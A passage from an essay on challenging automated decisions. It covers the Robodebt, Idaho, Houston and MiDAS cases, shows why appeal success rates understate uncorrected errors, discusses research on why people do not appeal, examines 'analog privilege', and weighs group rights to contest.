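The government conceded that the method was unlawful only in November 2019, in a Federal Court test case that Deanna Amato brought with help from a legal aid organisation. A class action for more than 400,000 people then ended in a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before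 the scheme began, that averaging income in this way would need new legislation, which no appeal about a single debt would have brought out.

The table compares how the faults came to light.

| System | People affected | From the first decisions to a halt, ruling or concession | What brought the fault to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho's budget tool | About 3,600 in the programme | July 2011 to March 2016 | Class action |
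| Houston's teacher scores | Teachers with scores, many of them among the union's 6,100 members | 2011 to May 2017 | Lawsuit by a union and individual teachers |
| Michigan's MiDAS | About 40,000 wrongly flagged | Late 2013 to August 2015 | Reporters, lawsuits and state auditors |
| Robodebt | More than 400,000 | 2015 to November 2019 | Individual appeals, then a test case that made the fault public |

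In all four cases, people needed the backing of a union, a legal charity or a newsroom to get this far. Disputes that exposed nothing rarely become well known, so these cases can show that challenges sometimes work, but not how often.

### What appeal figures leave out

Organisations can report how many people appeal and how many win, and these figures are useful but easy to misread. Idaho once let people ask a human to reconsider their budget, and reviewers raised 62% of the budgets in these cases before the department abolished the procedure. The rate for all participants would surely have been lower, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask. But a high success rate among those who ask does not mean that review catches most errors.

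Suppose that E budgets are too low, n people ask for a review, and reviewers raise a share s of these budgets, always correctly. The number of errors left is

U = E − n × s

Let E be 540, the upper end of the department's estimate, and let s be 0.62.

| People who ask for a review | Budgets corrected | Inadequate budgets left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 478 |
| 300 | 186 | 354 |
| 600 | 372 | 168 |

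The success rate is 62% in every row, so a department that published only this rate would look the same whether it had corrected a ninth of the errors or two-thirds of them.

Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide older Americans' public health insurance, shows the problem on a larger scale. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that these insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those, at least partly. That makes about 306,000 successful appeals, while about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If only 11% of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, there would be slightly more uncorrected mistakes than corrected ones.

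Nobody knows whether 11% is too high or too low. Doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the refusals they don't appeal are probably more often right. A reversal doesn't prove the first decision was a mistake, because the doctor may have since supplied a missing document. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part. But Emma Ziegler, in a note in Columbia Law Review (2026), argues that insurers' use of AI has made coverage decisions less accurate and harder to understand, and wants the government to improve patients' access to appeals.

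Platforms in the EU face a similar gap. The Digital Services Act makes them report how many complaints they receive about their moderation and how many decisions they reverse, but a platform that hid its complaint form could report very few reversals. To estimate how many undisputed removals were wrong, it could have fresh reviewers check a random sample of them. If they reversed 70 out of 1,000, the estimate would be about 7%. *Challenging the Machine* recommends that agencies monitor the number of challenges, since many may point to a flawed system. That is sensible, but a low number is reassuring only if a sample of undisputed decisions also shows few errors.

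### Why people with good reasons do not appeal

People may stay silent because they accept the decision, because they never understood it, or because they can't face the work. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* summarises research that Naveena Karusala and colleagues published in 2024 on refusals of housing assistance. They interviewed 44 people in the urban north-east of the United States and rural south India, including applicants, programme staff, and go-betweens such as lawyers, social workers and charity workers. Humans made these decisions without algorithms, and the researchers wanted to learn how people contest refusals before software adds another difficulty.

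Applicants needed to know why the agency had refused them, but this wasn't enough, because some were afraid to object and others didn't know the law. A human reviewer didn't solve the problem either, because applicants might not be able to speak in a way that officials found convincing. In India, where the difference in power was especially large, officials sometimes ignored them. This is another reason to doubt that a human reviewer makes an appeal fair, besides Sarra's worry that reviewers confirm whatever the software decided.

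Having someone stay with the applicant through the process did help. The researchers call this accompaniment, a term from the physician Paul Farmer. These go-betweens made people feel safer about objecting, helped them write a persuasive appeal and pressed officials to answer. American applicants often didn't know whom to call. This was less of a problem in the Indian villages, where charity workers went door to door. An agency could copy that approach by asking each person it refuses whether they want a helper to contact them, instead of printing a telephone number.

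The researchers also found ways to prevent refusals. In the United States, applicants had a right to explain their circumstances before an agency refused them because of a criminal record. Software could do something similar by requesting more information when a case falls close to the threshold. Ruth, who fell just short, might then have sent her receipt before the bank refused her. This safeguard would not help someone whom a false entry had pushed far below the threshold.

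Idaho's participants faced extreme forms of these barriers. In 2015, 859 of them had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. One coordinator told the court that none of her clients could manage an appeal alone, and that most could not read the notice. Their helpers, who were usually unpaid, had to gather documents, find witnesses and prepare for a hearing that took two to four hours. A manager told lawyers she was not aware of anything the department did to make sure that people without an advocate could appeal. It took a class action to get the settlement under which the state now trains and pays helpers, which goes some way towards providing accompaniment.

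### Human treatment for the well placed

The people who most need a human to look at their case may be the least likely to get one. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* defines its title phrase as the unearned ability to avoid AI systems and receive personal treatment instead. In one of its examples, child welfare software flags poor families who seek mental health care through Medicaid, while wealthier parents who pay a private therapist for the same condition never enter the data. On social media, governments and prominent users escape the crude automated moderation that ordinary users get.

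Influential people are well placed to get a fault repaired, which can keep it from being exposed. If a platform's software removes a senator's post and an employee restores it within the hour, the senator has little reason to ask how often the same thing happens to others. The quiet fix also removes one of the few complaints that the company could not ignore. Human review that only a few people can get may therefore keep a bad system running, even though the same review would count as a safeguard if everyone had it.

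Lévesque relies on legal analysis and case studies, and does not measure how common the privilege of avoiding software is. Lévesque also accepts that the boundaries of this privilege are unclear and may cut across class and race, since even a lawyer hoping to become a partner may have software tracking his productivity. Avoiding software isn't always an advantage, because someone with a good record but no connections might prefer a program to a prejudiced recruiter. The concern is strongest where software enforces rules or looks for wrongdoing, because people left out of those systems escape both their mistakes and their scrutiny.

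### A right for groups to contest

The lawyers in the Idaho case found the faults in the budget tool partly because they could demand the data behind everyone's budget. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, want the law to go further in this direction. They say recent American and European laws have moved towards involving the groups that AI systems affect, and argue that these groups should have rights, not just be consulted, including several versions of a group right to contest AI systems.

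One version of the right to challenge could let a representative pool many small complaints. Suppose 50 customers had loans too small to justify a $400 challenge each. If they shared an adviser who needed 20 hours at $40 an hour to prove a common error, each would pay $16. Another version could let a group challenge a system before anyone loses money. *Challenging the Machine* recommends that governments give public notice before they adopt an automated system, so that challengers can identify problems before many people suffer.

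People can use a group right to challenge automated decisions only if they can find one another. Houston's teachers had a union and Idaho's participants shared a programme, but applicants like Alice, who are shut out by a shared system, may never learn of one another. The right would help them only if a regulator or researcher found the pattern first.

Members of a group may also want different things. Correcting one Houston teacher's score could lower a colleague's. In Idaho, some participants might have preferred an imperfect new assessment in 2022 to a long fight over its secret manual. The fight had a wider purpose, since 20 states and the District of Columbia use the same assessment, according to the ACLU of Idaho, but it delayed a new system for participants who wanted one sooner. News From The States reports that in 2026 legislators proposed cutting the rates paid to care providers,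 some arguing that earlier increases were partly meant for the new tool, which never came into use. Any group right therefore needs rules about who may speak for the group and a way for members to object or leave.

Finally, a group can win its challenge without fixing an individual member's decision. A ruling against the budget tool doesn't correct an assessor's mistaken note that a particular woman can dress herself. She still needs someone to review her form, so a settlement that replaced personal appeals with a general remedy would leave her worse off. The right to bring a group challenge is most useful for faults in the method, which one person can rarely prove, and it should leave her free to contest what the assessor wrote about her.
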